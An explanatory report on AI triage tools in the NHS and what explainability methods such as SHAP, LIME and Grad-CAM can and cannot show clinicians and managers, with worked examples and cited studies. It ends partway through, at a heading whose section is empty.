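# Opaque triage tools in health services: what explainability requirements can and cannot deliver to clinicians and managers

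## How triage tools work and why some cannot be inspected

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency, so that staff can see the sickest first and direct everyone else to a suitable service. In England's National Health Service (NHS), nurses triage patients arriving at emergency departments, receptionists triage patients who phone general practice (GP) surgeries, and call handlers triage for NHS 111, the phone and online service for urgent problems. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* that triage in general practice is less about diagnosis than about working out what a patient is asking for and who should deal with it.

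A triage tool is software that does part of the work of sorting patients. Some triage tools are black boxes, meaning that users cannot inspect how they get from input to output. In response, suppliers increasingly face requests for explanations in laws, official guidance and tenders. How useful an explanation is depends on why the tool is opaque, and the term "black box" covers several different reasons.

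### From patient to action

The usual inputs are vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature, oxygen level), age, the main complaint and the medical history. Some tools take text typed by the patient, or a photograph. The output is a score, a category such as "urgent", or a route such as "pharmacy" or "A&E" (accident and emergency, the British name for an emergency department).

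Before a score can be used, somebody has to pick a threshold above which the tool raises an alert or assigns a higher priority. A lower threshold catches more of the sick but produces more false alarms, all of which staff have to answer, so the choice depends on staffing and tolerable risk as much as on statistics. A tool that returns only a category or a route also has thresholds, but the supplier has already set them and users cannot see them. NHS 111 is an example of cautious design. Its software follows fixed question-and-answer rules, and Shaw and colleagues note that such systems may send patients to a higher level of care than they need when information is limited.

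### Four kinds of tool

The easiest kind to read is a points score. The National Early Warning Score, now in its second version as NEWS2, helps hospital staff spot patients who are deteriorating, and most NHS hospitals had adopted it by 2017. Staff take seven routine observations, look up the points for each on a one-page chart, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), and add them up. Here is an invented patient:

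| Observation | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Air or extra oxygen | Air | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 mmHg | 1 |
| Pulse | 104 a minute | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

Under the College's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 means medium risk and an urgent response, and 7 or more means high risk. A score of 3 on any single observation also requires an urgent review, even if the total is low. When the total is 5 or more, the nurse immediately informs the medical team, requests an urgent assessment and repeats the observations at least hourly, according to *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017).

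Anyone can challenge this scoring table, and people have. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) explains why age earns no points (the developers saw no good case for an arbitrary weighting) and warns against using the score in pregnancy. It also records a fault in the first version. Some patients with chronic lung disease do best at an oxygen saturation of 88–92%, which the original table treated as an emergency worth 3 points. The reviewers worried that staff would give these patients more oxygen to bring the score down, which can harm them, so NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for them. It is hard to see how anyone would have traced that risk to its cause without seeing the table.

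A machine-learned model is built from past records instead of a committee's table. Developers give an algorithm past cases and a label, the recorded outcome the model is to predict, and the algorithm finds the combination of inputs that predicts it best. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, built such models from the triage records of 1,842 adults at a hospital in Luzhou, China. The sixteen inputs include most of the NEWS2 observations, along with age, pain, type of complaint, existing illnesses and the urgency level the triage nurse had already assigned. The output is the probability of a critical event within 72 hours, such as a move to intensive care, resuscitation or death. The model they examined most closely uses XGBoost, an algorithm that builds a long series of small decision trees,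 each correcting the errors of those before it, and adds up the results. A patient person can follow any one tree, but the sum is much harder to follow. This is still a research model, and Wu and colleagues want it tested on patients from elsewhere before anyone uses it in care.

An image classifier typically passes the pixels of a photograph through a neural network, layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights, to produce a probability or a category. Nobody wrote the rules, and few if any of the weights correspond to anything a dermatologist would name. Skin cancer is the obvious use because referrals often include a picture. *AI tools that assess and triage skin lesions*, a notice NHS England published in January 2026, invited suppliers to describe tools that could sort urgent skin cancer referrals. Plans were at such an early stage that the notice gives the contract a nominal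 value of £1.

The last kind of tool works on free text. Patchs, an online consultation system from Spectra Analytics, lets patients type their problem into a form, and an optional AI feature flags the request as urgent or an emergency based on its wording. Staff see the flag, and the patient may be advised to go to an emergency department, according to the trial registration, ISRCTN's *AI triage in general practice* (2024). Screenshots from a related project, *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* (2025), show the software pre-filling the triage decision and sorting the practice's inbox by urgency.

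The registration does not make clear whether Patchs currently runs on a language model, as it mentions only computers trained to identify urgent requests. The University of Manchester's *Improving the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Triage in Primary Care* describes plans to rebuild the Patchs models in four ways: logistic regression (a weighted sum of inputs), XGBoost, an older kind of neural network for sequences, and a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. All four will be trained to reproduce the triage decisions that practice staff made. Whichever method is used, a model trained this way cannot do better than the staff when judged against their decisions, and it will learn their mistakes along with their skill.

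Products on the market often mix these kinds. Shaw and colleagues describe systems that combine machine learning with hand-written clinical rules and draw on requests, records and appointment capacity.

### Five measures of performance

The Luzhou model illustrates the measures that suppliers quote. Wu and colleagues tested it on 553 patients, 64 of whom had a critical event, using a predicted risk of 10.6% as the threshold for flagging a patient. Going by their percentages, the model flagged 42 of the 64 patients who had a critical event and 105 of the 489 who did not.

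Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom the tool flags (42 of 64, or 66%). Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it leaves unflagged (384 of 489, or 79%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are urgent (42 of 147, or 29%). The tool missed 22 patients who became critically ill, and five in seven of its flags were false.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a tool scores a random urgent patient above a random non-urgent one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The model reached 0.83. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated tool, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk have the outcome. A tool can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For instance, if it doubles everyone's risk, a threshold meant to flag patients at 10% risk will flag them at 5%.

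The AUC is usually the headline number, but it is the least useful of the five to somebody running a department because it involves no threshold. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies and concluded that a good AUC does not show that a tool improves patient outcomes or is ready for use. It also found that calibration was poorly reported and that there was too little external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it.

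Positive predictive value is especially hard to carry over from one group of patients to another. Wu and colleagues studied only patients who went on to observation or hospital care, a group drawn from 2,518 of the 61,384 adult visits that went through electronic triage. Of the patients studied, 11.6% had a critical event. A triage nurse has to assess the whole queue, because she does not yet know which patients will need observation or hospital care. If only 2% of the queue had a critical event, positive predictive value would fall from 29% to about 6%, or roughly sixteen false alarms for every true one, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

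### Complexity, secrecy and change

The kind of opacity most people have in mind is complexity, where nobody can follow the calculation, including the people who built the tool. Disclosure does not solve this. A supplier could publish every weight in a skin-lesion network and the dermatologist still could not follow how it reached its output. The remaining options are to use a simpler model, to add a post-hoc explanation (an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate step), or to test how the tool performs without trying to explain its inner workings. Sometimes the simpler model performs almost as well. In the Luzhou data, logistic regression, whose weights would fit on an index card, had an average AUC of 0.821 in repeated testing, against 0.831 for XGBoost.

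A tool can also be opaque because its supplier does not disclose the calculation, however simple it is. For example, a company could put the NEWS2 chart on a private server and sell access to the total. The arithmetic would be as easy as before, but a nurse who entered seven observations and received a 6 could not tell whether one bad reading or five mild ones produced the number, whether age counted, or whether the tool used the right oxygen scale for a patient with lung disease. An elaborate post-hoc explanation would make little sense, because the company could disclose the chart instead. With so few inputs, a determined buyer could reconstruct the chart by entering made-up patients and noting the totals, but this would not be feasible for a tool that takes free text.

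Rapid Health's *Smart Triage*, listed in the British government's catalogue of software for public bodies, offers GP practices automated assessment within "clinician-defined protocols". The phrase suggests rules that somebody could write down and a doctor could read, but the catalogue entry does not set them out. A practice can configure some pathways itself and may well see more once it becomes a customer, but a buyer still comparing products has little information beyond that phrase.

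Changes to a tool are the source of opacity that buyers most easily overlook. A supplier may have described the tool fully and honestly, but the version now in use may be different. Under the 2012 version of NEWS, staff could record a patient who was awake but newly confused as alert, for 0 points; NEWS2 gives new confusion 3 points. If the patient in the table above were also newly confused, the total could be 6 under the 2012 version and 9 under NEWS2. Anyone can find this difference because the College published both versions, but users of commercial software depend on the supplier to tell them what has changed. The University of Manchester team intends to use Patchs AI's normal software updates to install its best new models in practices that already have the product. Depending on which approach is chosen, a large language model could start producing the flags that staff already know,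 while the screen looks much the same. An explanation of the earlier version would not cover the new model. The remedies are version numbers, advance notice of changes and repeat testing.

One product can have all three problems at once, and a requirement to "explain the algorithm" mainly addresses complexity. Part of the confusion comes from terminology. Transparency concerns what the supplier discloses: the training data, the intended use, the version, the test results, perhaps the code. A model is interpretable when a person can read its full calculation. An explanation is an account of an output, and it may or may not match what the model did. A neural network with published weights is transparent but not interpretable, while the secret NEWS2 on the private server is interpretable but not transparent. Writers in the field do not keep to these distinctions. Wu and colleagues call their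 work with XGBoost both "explainable" and "interpretable" because they use SHAP, a method that divides a score among the inputs after the model has produced it. By the definitions above, SHAP provides an explanation but does not make the model interpretable.

### Where the tools are in use in 2026

English general practice is the main setting. The University of Manchester team notes that most practices now take requests through online forms. Patients can submit these without speaking to anybody, so no receptionist can notice that a "bit of indigestion" sounds like a heart attack. Klinik and Patchs AI are among the products marketed as able to spot such cases. Shaw and colleagues spoke to 20 people from the NHS, industry and policy while planning their research, and report that it is difficult to judge how robust such tools are beyond the advertising claims.

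A much larger deployment is under way in the NHS App, where an AI triage tool is due to reach more than 200,000 people within twelve months and all users by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service or passes the information to clinicians. NHS England calls the trial behind the rollout a success, citing a 29% fall in the number of people queuing on the phone at one practice in Sussex. Shorter phone queues benefit patients, but they do not show whether the tool correctly identified urgent cases. Stan (2026) reported in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that health leaders have questioned the evidence base.

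Emergency departments have the longer research record. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises one evaluation in which nurses with an AI tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. For the coming winter, NHS England is pressing hospitals to adopt a simpler tool, kiosks or tablets on which arriving patients answer questions about their symptoms and history. LBC's *Health bosses introducing 'iPad-style check-ins' for A&E patients* reports that they are at 18 hospital sites and does not describe them as AI. One campaigner for older people still feared a case of "computer says no". Patients cannot inspect a fixed questionnaire with hidden rules any more than they can inspect a neural network.

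The evidence comes mostly from hospitals, while the big rollout is happening at the point of first contact. Because of this mismatch, RAND Europe, a research institute, and the University of Oxford are carrying out a rapid evaluation. The project summary, RAND Europe's *Using AI to support triage and navigation in the NHS*, reports that little is known about how the NHS uses AI triage, what works, or for whom. In the protocol, Shaw and colleagues add that the claimed benefits in primary care are often hypotheses, that more research is needed to compare AI errors with human errors, and that there is very little evidence on how to evaluate these tools. The healthcare organisation is currently responsible for clinical decisions, but it is unclear how liability would be divided if a tool began to act without human review. The team expects to finish at the end of January 2027, by which time the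 NHS App tool should have reached many of its first 200,000 patients.

### The clinician's question and the manager's

When a triage tool flags a patient, the clinician has to decide whether to act on the score. She has information the tool lacks, such as how the patient looks, and would like to know whether the score reflects something she missed or something irrelevant.

The manager who bought the tool has different questions: whether it works with local patients and staff, which patients it fails, and who is accountable when it fails. An explanation of one patient's score cannot answer them, because none of them is about a single patient. For example, the Luzhou model missed 22 patients. Software could have explained each of their low scores, but without an alert, a clinician would have had little reason to open the explanation.

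## How a risk score is divided among its inputs, and where the division misleads

A clinician who wants to know how a model reached a score, but cannot read the model, usually gets a feature attribution, which assigns some of the score's points to heart rate, some to age, and so on. The standard method for models that work on tables of measurements is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Wu and colleagues used in Luzhou. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, a review of cancer prediction, reports that SHAP is used far more often than rival methods in the medical literature.

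An attribution helps the clinician only if it is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used. SHAP has a mathematical guarantee that covers less than most readers assume.

### Dividing twenty points between two findings

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's winnings when each member's contribution depends on who else is on the team. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the winnings.

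Take an invented triage model with two inputs:

| Patient | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Normal heart rate, 75 or under | 5% |
| Fast heart rate, 75 or under | 10% |
| Normal heart rate, over 75 | 8% |
| Fast heart rate, over 75 | 25% |

The patient in the last row scores 20 percentage points higher than the patient in the first. The share of those points attributed to her fast heart rate depends on which input is added first. If heart rate is added first, it raises the risk by 5 points, from 5% to 10%, and her age then adds 15. If age is added first, it adds only 3 points, and heart rate then adds 17. Shapley's method averages the two orders, which gives heart rate (5 + 17) / 2 = 11 points and age (3 + 15) / 2 = 9 points, for a total of 20.

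With more inputs the principle is the same. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ the prediction when the model knows only the inputs in the group $S$. The attribution of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula takes every possible group of the other inputs, measures how much the prediction changes when input $i$ joins the group, and computes a weighted average of the changes. The fraction is each group's weight, which is the share of all orderings in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. With two inputs, both weights are one half. With 23 inputs, there are more than four million groups to try for each input, so software usually estimates the answer from a sample. For models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost, a shortcut gives the exact answer.

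Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills each gap with values from a set of reference patients, runs the model on the completed records and averages the results. The starting point, before any of the patient's own values are used, is therefore the average prediction for the reference patients.

Lundberg and Lee's guarantee rests on three properties. The attributions and the starting point add up to the actual prediction. An absent input receives an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. Only Shapley's formula gives one number per input and satisfies all three. These properties ensure that the score is divided consistently, but the attributions do not show what the score would be if the heart rate were normal, which is often what a clinician wants to know.

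A points score is easy to divide among its inputs. If a breathing rate of 22 earns 2 points on NEWS2 and the reference patients average half a point for breathing, SHAP attributes 1.5 points to breathing. Anyone with the chart can already see this, and Lundberg and Lee note that a simple model is its own best explanation.

The other common method is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). It makes many altered copies of one case, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the original. The weights in the sum are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee showed that one way of setting the copies' influence reproduces Shapley values. LIME usually sets it by a rule of thumb, so the weights need not add up to the prediction.

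### Compared with whom?

The example compared the patient with somebody aged 75 or under whose heart rate was normal. If the reference patient is instead over 75 with a normal heart rate, the starting point is 8%. Her age then adds nothing, because both patients are over 75, and her heart rate adds 17 points in either order. The division has changed, although the model and the patient are the same as before.

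Both explanations are correct. The first explains why the score is 25% instead of 5%, and the second why it is 25% instead of 8%. But a clinician who sees only the bars cannot tell which comparison the software made. The model does use age, since the score would be 10% if the patient were 70, but "age: 0" could easily lead the clinician to think that it doesn't.

In practice, software usually averages over a group of reference patients. If all of them have a normal heart rate and half are over 75, heart rate receives 14 points and age 4.5. A supplier who updated the reference group to match a town with many pensioners would reduce the points given to age without changing the model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of reference data.

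Researchers choose different baselines. The method in *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) compares each patient with an average healthy one. That comparison suits explaining what is wrong with a patient, but a triage nurse wants to know why this patient should go ahead of the others in the queue, most of whom are not healthy either. Using the queue's average as the baseline also has a drawback. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the "average" patient may not resemble any typical case.

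According to *RelShap* (2026), switching between reference sets makes a negligible difference when their distributions are similar, but causes problems when one is heavily skewed. A supplier therefore needs to state which population its reference patients came from, but need not worry much about which thousand of last year's patients it uses.

### Inputs that measure the same thing

SHAP fills gaps with values from reference patients, which works best when the inputs are unrelated, but clinical measurements are usually related. Suppose a model uses systolic blood pressure (the peak with each heartbeat) and mean blood pressure. SHAP may combine the patient's systolic pressure of 85 with a reference patient's mean of 95, which is impossible because the mean cannot exceed the peak. The model's training data included no such case, but SHAP still counts the model's prediction for it in the average.

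An alternative, conditional SHAP, fills the gaps with values that are realistic given what is already known about the patient. *DynSHAP* (2026) distinguishes between what the model would predict if somebody changed one input alone and what it would predict for a realistic patient with that value. Conditional SHAP estimates the second, but it can also mislead a developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. For example, a model might use creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, but not eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine. Conditional SHAP can still give eGFR credit, because knowing it reveals roughly what the creatinine must be.

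Even without impossible patients, the division between overlapping inputs can be arbitrary. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* illustrates this with creatinine and eGFR, both measures of kidney function. Two models could make nearly identical predictions, with one relying on creatinine alone and the other on some of both. Kidney function would appear as one long bar near the top of the list for the first model and as two short bars further down for the second.

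One remedy is to group related inputs and give each group a single number, as *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers some theoretical support, proving that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one set of correlated inputs, and giving a positive result for attributions to groups. Clinicians lose little from the grouping, since they probably think in terms of "kidney function" anyway.

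### Two models with the same explanation

In the invented model a fast heart rate alone adds 5 points and old age alone adds 3, but together they add 20. The remaining 12 points come from the combination, and SHAP gives half of them to each finding. Once it has done so, nobody can tell from the two numbers that there was a combination at all. Here is the same model beside a second one in which the findings simply add up:

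| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 5% | 5% |
| Fast heart rate only | 10% | 16% |
| Over 75 only | 8% | 14% |
| Both | 25% | 25% |
| SHAP value, heart rate | 11 points | 11 points |
| SHAP value, age | 9 points | 9 points |

Suppose the nurse finds that the pulse sensor had slipped and the heart rate is normal. The first model's score drops to 8% and the second's to 14%. If the threshold is 10%, the correction removes only the first model's flag. The nurse could not have predicted this difference from the explanations, and might subtract 11 points from 25% and expect a score of 14%, which is right only for the second model.

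A variant of SHAP reports interactions separately and would show the 12 points. But 23 inputs form 253 pairs, too many for anyone to read in a busy department.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a more realistic case, in which a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease. Her patient is 43 and the SHAP value for age is −0.22. She cannot conclude from this that similar patients have similar values, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were ten years older, or that predicted risk rises with age in general. In one of their examples, attributions for age rose with age among a patient's 50 closest neighbours, yet the patient's own prediction fell when the researchers increased only his age. This was probably because changing his age also changed the attributions of other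 inputs, such as chest pain on exercise.

The second and third conclusions do hold when a model is additive, meaning that each input contributes separately, as in the second model in the table. Günther and colleagues would therefore require suppliers to check how close the model is to additive for patients like the one on the screen, and to print the result beside the explanation. Their "explanation card" shows how far the prediction moves when age varies. If the range is too wide, the card shows that the attribution plot does not describe the model's behaviour. This seems reasonable to ask of a supplier, who has the model needed to run the check, which the doctor does not.

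### A second run or a second method

Software that estimates Shapley values from a sample can give a different answer each time it runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it repeatedly on the same model and the same cases, using 100 reference records each time. With a neural network trained on a large set of credit records, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, one of them about diabetes, the top-ranked input stayed the same about 96% of the time. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. Condensing the reference data into a few typical records made the runs agree, but the top three inputs they agreed on often differed from those produced with the full data.

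These results do not apply to the exact calculation for tree models. However, Hwang and colleagues found that, for small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. A hospital that accepts a routine update could see different reasons on the screen even if the tool is as accurate as before.

How developers code the inputs also affects how the score is divided. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), sorting numerical inputs into bands changed SHAP values enough to reorder the middle of the ranking in some cases, while many predictions hardly changed. The top of the ranking stayed the same, so the effect matters less to a clinician who reads only the first three inputs.

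Switching explanation methods causes more trouble. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four non-medical datasets, covering criminal risk scores, credit, news articles and photographs. On the news articles, most pairs of methods gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank. The methods disagreed about as much on neural networks as on logistic regression, or more. However, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about photographs when both worked with the same large patches of the image.

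In a small group of 14 practitioners who had encountered conflicting explanations and described how they dealt with them, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, about a third of the answers favoured the one that better matched intuition. Clinicians would probably do the same. If a model has learned something absurd, an accurate explanation should look absurd too, and anyone who chooses by intuition will reject it.

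*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test that comes close to triage. The test added sentences with clinical warning signs to short patient descriptions, along with distracting material, and checked which words each method ranked highest. Among cases that the models classified correctly, about half of the top words from SHAP and LIME came from the warning sentences, against a third for a random ranking. Ranking words by how much the score changed when each was deleted did slightly better, at 55–56%. The explanations may have missed what the models used, or the models may have reached the right answer partly from the wrong words, and it is hard to tell which.

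### What no attribution of this kind can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. The theorem covers every method that, like SHAP, produces attributions that add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting point, and that gives each input in an additive model exactly what it would receive on its own. The theorem also requires a model flexible enough to behave one way near the patient and another way further off, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

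Suppose someone sees only the attribution for heart rate and has to judge whether a slightly faster heart rate would raise or lower the score. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing. For any behaviour near the patient, they could construct a model with that behaviour and any attribution they chose, by changing how it behaves elsewhere in the range covered by the reference patients. A positive attribution therefore does not show that raising the input raises the score, and an attribution of zero does not show that the input is irrelevant. They cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers had concluded from an attribution of zero that an input was irrelevant.

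SHAP can also mislead on models that were not built to defeat it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. In almost all the tests, SHAP performed close to guessing at telling which way a change in an input would move the output, and whether the output would respond at all. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

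None of the eight datasets was clinical. The theorem does not apply to linear models. Tree models such as XGBoost, whose predictions change in steps, do not strictly meet its conditions either, but this offers little protection because a small decision tree can reproduce either of the two invented models with identical explanations.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest testing the model directly instead. Someone who wants to know what the score would be with a normal heart rate can enter one and read the result. A systematic check takes more work. They estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to establish, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity, whether a reasonably smooth model responds to small changes in any of ten inputs. That is not many for a model that scores a patient in milliseconds.

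### An attribution is not a cause

Suppose SHAP were perfectly faithful. It would still describe the model and not the patient.

Blood lactate often rises in severe infection, and doctors tend to test for it when they are worried about a patient. In past records, patients without a lactate test did better on average, because a doctor had looked at them and seen no need for one. A model trained on those records may learn that "no lactate test ordered" means low risk, and SHAP will correctly show that this input lowered the score. That does not mean that leaving out the test makes patients safer. If the hospital starts using the tool when patients arrive, before a doctor has seen them, none will have had a lactate test, so the missing test will lower every score without indicating lower risk.

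A similar pattern appeared in *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, where severe anxiety and self-harm pushed a model towards predicting milder suicidal thoughts. The researchers put this down to clinicians emphasising some symptoms over others when they write up complicated consultations. It would be wrong and dangerous to read the attribution as evidence that severe anxiety and self-harm make suicidal thoughts milder.

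Inputs that do reflect the patient's condition can also mislead. In the first invented model, entering a normal heart rate lowers the score from 25% to 8%. But if the heart is racing because of an infection, the fast rate is a sign of the danger, and a drug that slows it would lower the score without treating the infection, and could do harm. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, similarly cautions that a high rank in its SHAP results does not mean a factor, such as embryo quality, would change the outcome if doctors altered it.

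### Who the doctor is: a study of hospital admissions

In a study from the Mayo Clinic in Phoenix, Arizona, *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?*, Brown, Marostica and Martini (2026) trained ten kinds of model to predict whether a patient would be admitted, using 23 inputs available at the end of triage. They trained the models on 186,094 emergency visits from 2020 to 2023 and tested them on 58,151 visits from 2024. They then trained each model again with one more input, provider identity, meaning the first emergency clinician assigned to the patient.

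Adding the provider as an input changed the AUC by no more than 0.003 in any model, although admission rates ranged from 24.3% to 39.9% among the 44 busiest providers, which gave reason to expect that it would help. The AUC of the best model, CatBoost (a relative of XGBoost), went from 0.8906 to 0.8911.

Brown and colleagues ran SHAP on the two best models, using the exact calculation for trees and 3,000 visits from 2024. Both models had the same five leading inputs: breathing rate, the urgency level assigned by the triage nurse, temperature, type of complaint and age. A hospital that hoped for a second opinion independent of the nurse would learn from this that both models rely heavily on the nurse's judgement.

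The SHAP results contain no information about the providers because the researchers ran SHAP only on the models that did not include them. The finding about providers came from comparing models trained with and without that input. The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients overall, and most providers' admission rates lay within a few points of the average, so a real difference between a cautious doctor and a relaxed one would barely change it. Brown and colleagues attribute the spread in admission rates mainly to differences in the patients each provider saw. That may be right, but neither the AUC nor SHAP can confirm it. SHAP values for the models that included the provider could at least have indicated whether some patients' scores depended on who was on shift.

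Breathing rate ranked first among the inputs in CatBoost and second in XGBoost, and the SHAP plots showed a fast rate pushing predictions towards admission. But the median rate was lower for admitted patients than for those sent home, at 16 against 17, and 16 against 18 in 2024. A minority of patients with very fast breathing may account for the high rank. Alternatively, staff may tend to write down a customary 16 or 18 without counting, and the model may have learned something about who gets a careful measurement. SHAP cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the second would be a poor reason to admit a patient.

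Systolic and diastolic blood pressure overlap, so ranking them separately can understate the importance of blood pressure. CatBoost ranks diastolic pressure seventh and systolic tenth, but together they could contribute more than oxygen saturation, which is sixth. Being female lowered the predicted chance of admission, which Brown and colleagues describe as a "modest protective association". The model was trained to predict whether a doctor admitted the patient, so the association may reflect women being less ill, or doctors admitting them less readily than men with the same findings.

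The paper concludes that SHAP explanations are suitable for bedside use, but it does not test how clinicians respond to them.

### Where attributions earn their keep

Developers and auditors can use attributions more safely because they have the data and can investigate anything odd. Suppose a model expects temperatures in Fahrenheit, but one ward's software sends them in Celsius. A feverish patient's temperature of 39°C is then processed as 39°F, far below normal, and temperature dominates her score. A developer can tell from this that something is wrong with the record, even without trusting the exact number of points. A high rank for a bed number or the day of the week is a similar warning sign. The breathing rates in Phoenix are a good example of a ranking that should prompt someone to check the original records.

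When an implausible input receives a large attribution, auditors can investigate by changing its value and rerunning the model, or by removing the input and retraining, as Brown and colleagues did with the provider. A small attribution does not show that the model ignores an input, since SHAP did little better than guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues used it to detect what their networks responded to. Krishna and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that developers can make a problematic model produce attributions that look acceptable.

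Averaging the attributions over thousands of patients also reveals patterns in a model that no single case would show. For example, a developer might find "no lactate test ordered" among the ten most influential inputs. The developer can then check when doctors order the test, see that no one will have ordered it when a patient first arrives, and remove the input before the tool is used on patients.

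## Heat maps, similar cases and written reasons

Feature attributions suit tools that work on tables of measurements, because clinicians understand inputs such as heart rate. The inputs of an image tool are pixels, and clinicians learn nothing from the contribution of a single pixel. Image tools usually come with a heat map instead, a coloured layer marking the regions that most influenced the output. Some show past images that resemble the patient's. Tools that use a language model can give written reasons.

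*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to the reader, from faithful ones, which match what the model did. A plausible explanation can convince people even if it is unfaithful or the model is wrong. Clinicians can judge at a glance whether a heat map, similar case or written reason is plausible, but testing whether it is faithful takes experiments on the model.

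### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the most common heat-map methods, designed for convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns in successive layers. For example, such a network might give a photograph of a mole a high score for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

1. The last scanning layer produces a stack of small grids. Each grid records where one learned pattern appears in the photograph, and how strongly.
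2. For each grid, the software calculates how much the melanoma score would change if the values in the grid rose slightly. The average over all cells is the grid's weight.
3. The software multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the result to the size of the photograph and colours it.

If $A^k$ is grid number $k$, with $Z$ cells, and $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, the weights and the map are

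$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L^c=\max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

The fourth step removes everything that counted against melanoma, so the clinician sees only the evidence for it. The map is also coarse, although its smooth colours hide this. A network that produces 10-by-10 grids divides a chest X-ray into squares several centimetres wide.

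### The same bright patch, different conclusions

The software could make a second map of the same photograph, this time for the answer "harmless mole". The bright patch may well cover the mole again, because the evidence for either answer is there. Neither map shows whether the network responded to an irregular border, the colour, or a hair across the skin.

Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) recount in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that models for detecting a collapsed lung have relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. Suppose an emergency department used such a model to move urgent X-rays to the top of the queue. If the heat map lit up the upper right chest, the radiologist might assume that the model had found the edge of the collapsed lung, even though the drain passes through the same area. A model that relied on the drain would prioritise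 patients who had already been treated and might miss those who had not. The map would not show which feature the model had used, but staff could find out whether it relied on the drain by editing the drain out of the image and rerunning the model.

Selvaraju and colleagues noted that their Grad-CAM heat map for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat but did not show why the network chose that kind of cat. They therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, a finer-grained method, and the resulting Guided Grad-CAM image highlighted the cat's stripes.

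Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, then tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until the network was useless. Plain Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without learning anything. So the stripes would have shown up whether or not the network used them, and the refinement that seemed to explain the answer mostly traced the picture. Aktas and colleagues cite this experiment in a general warning about heat maps, although plain Grad-CAM passed the test.

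### What later tests found

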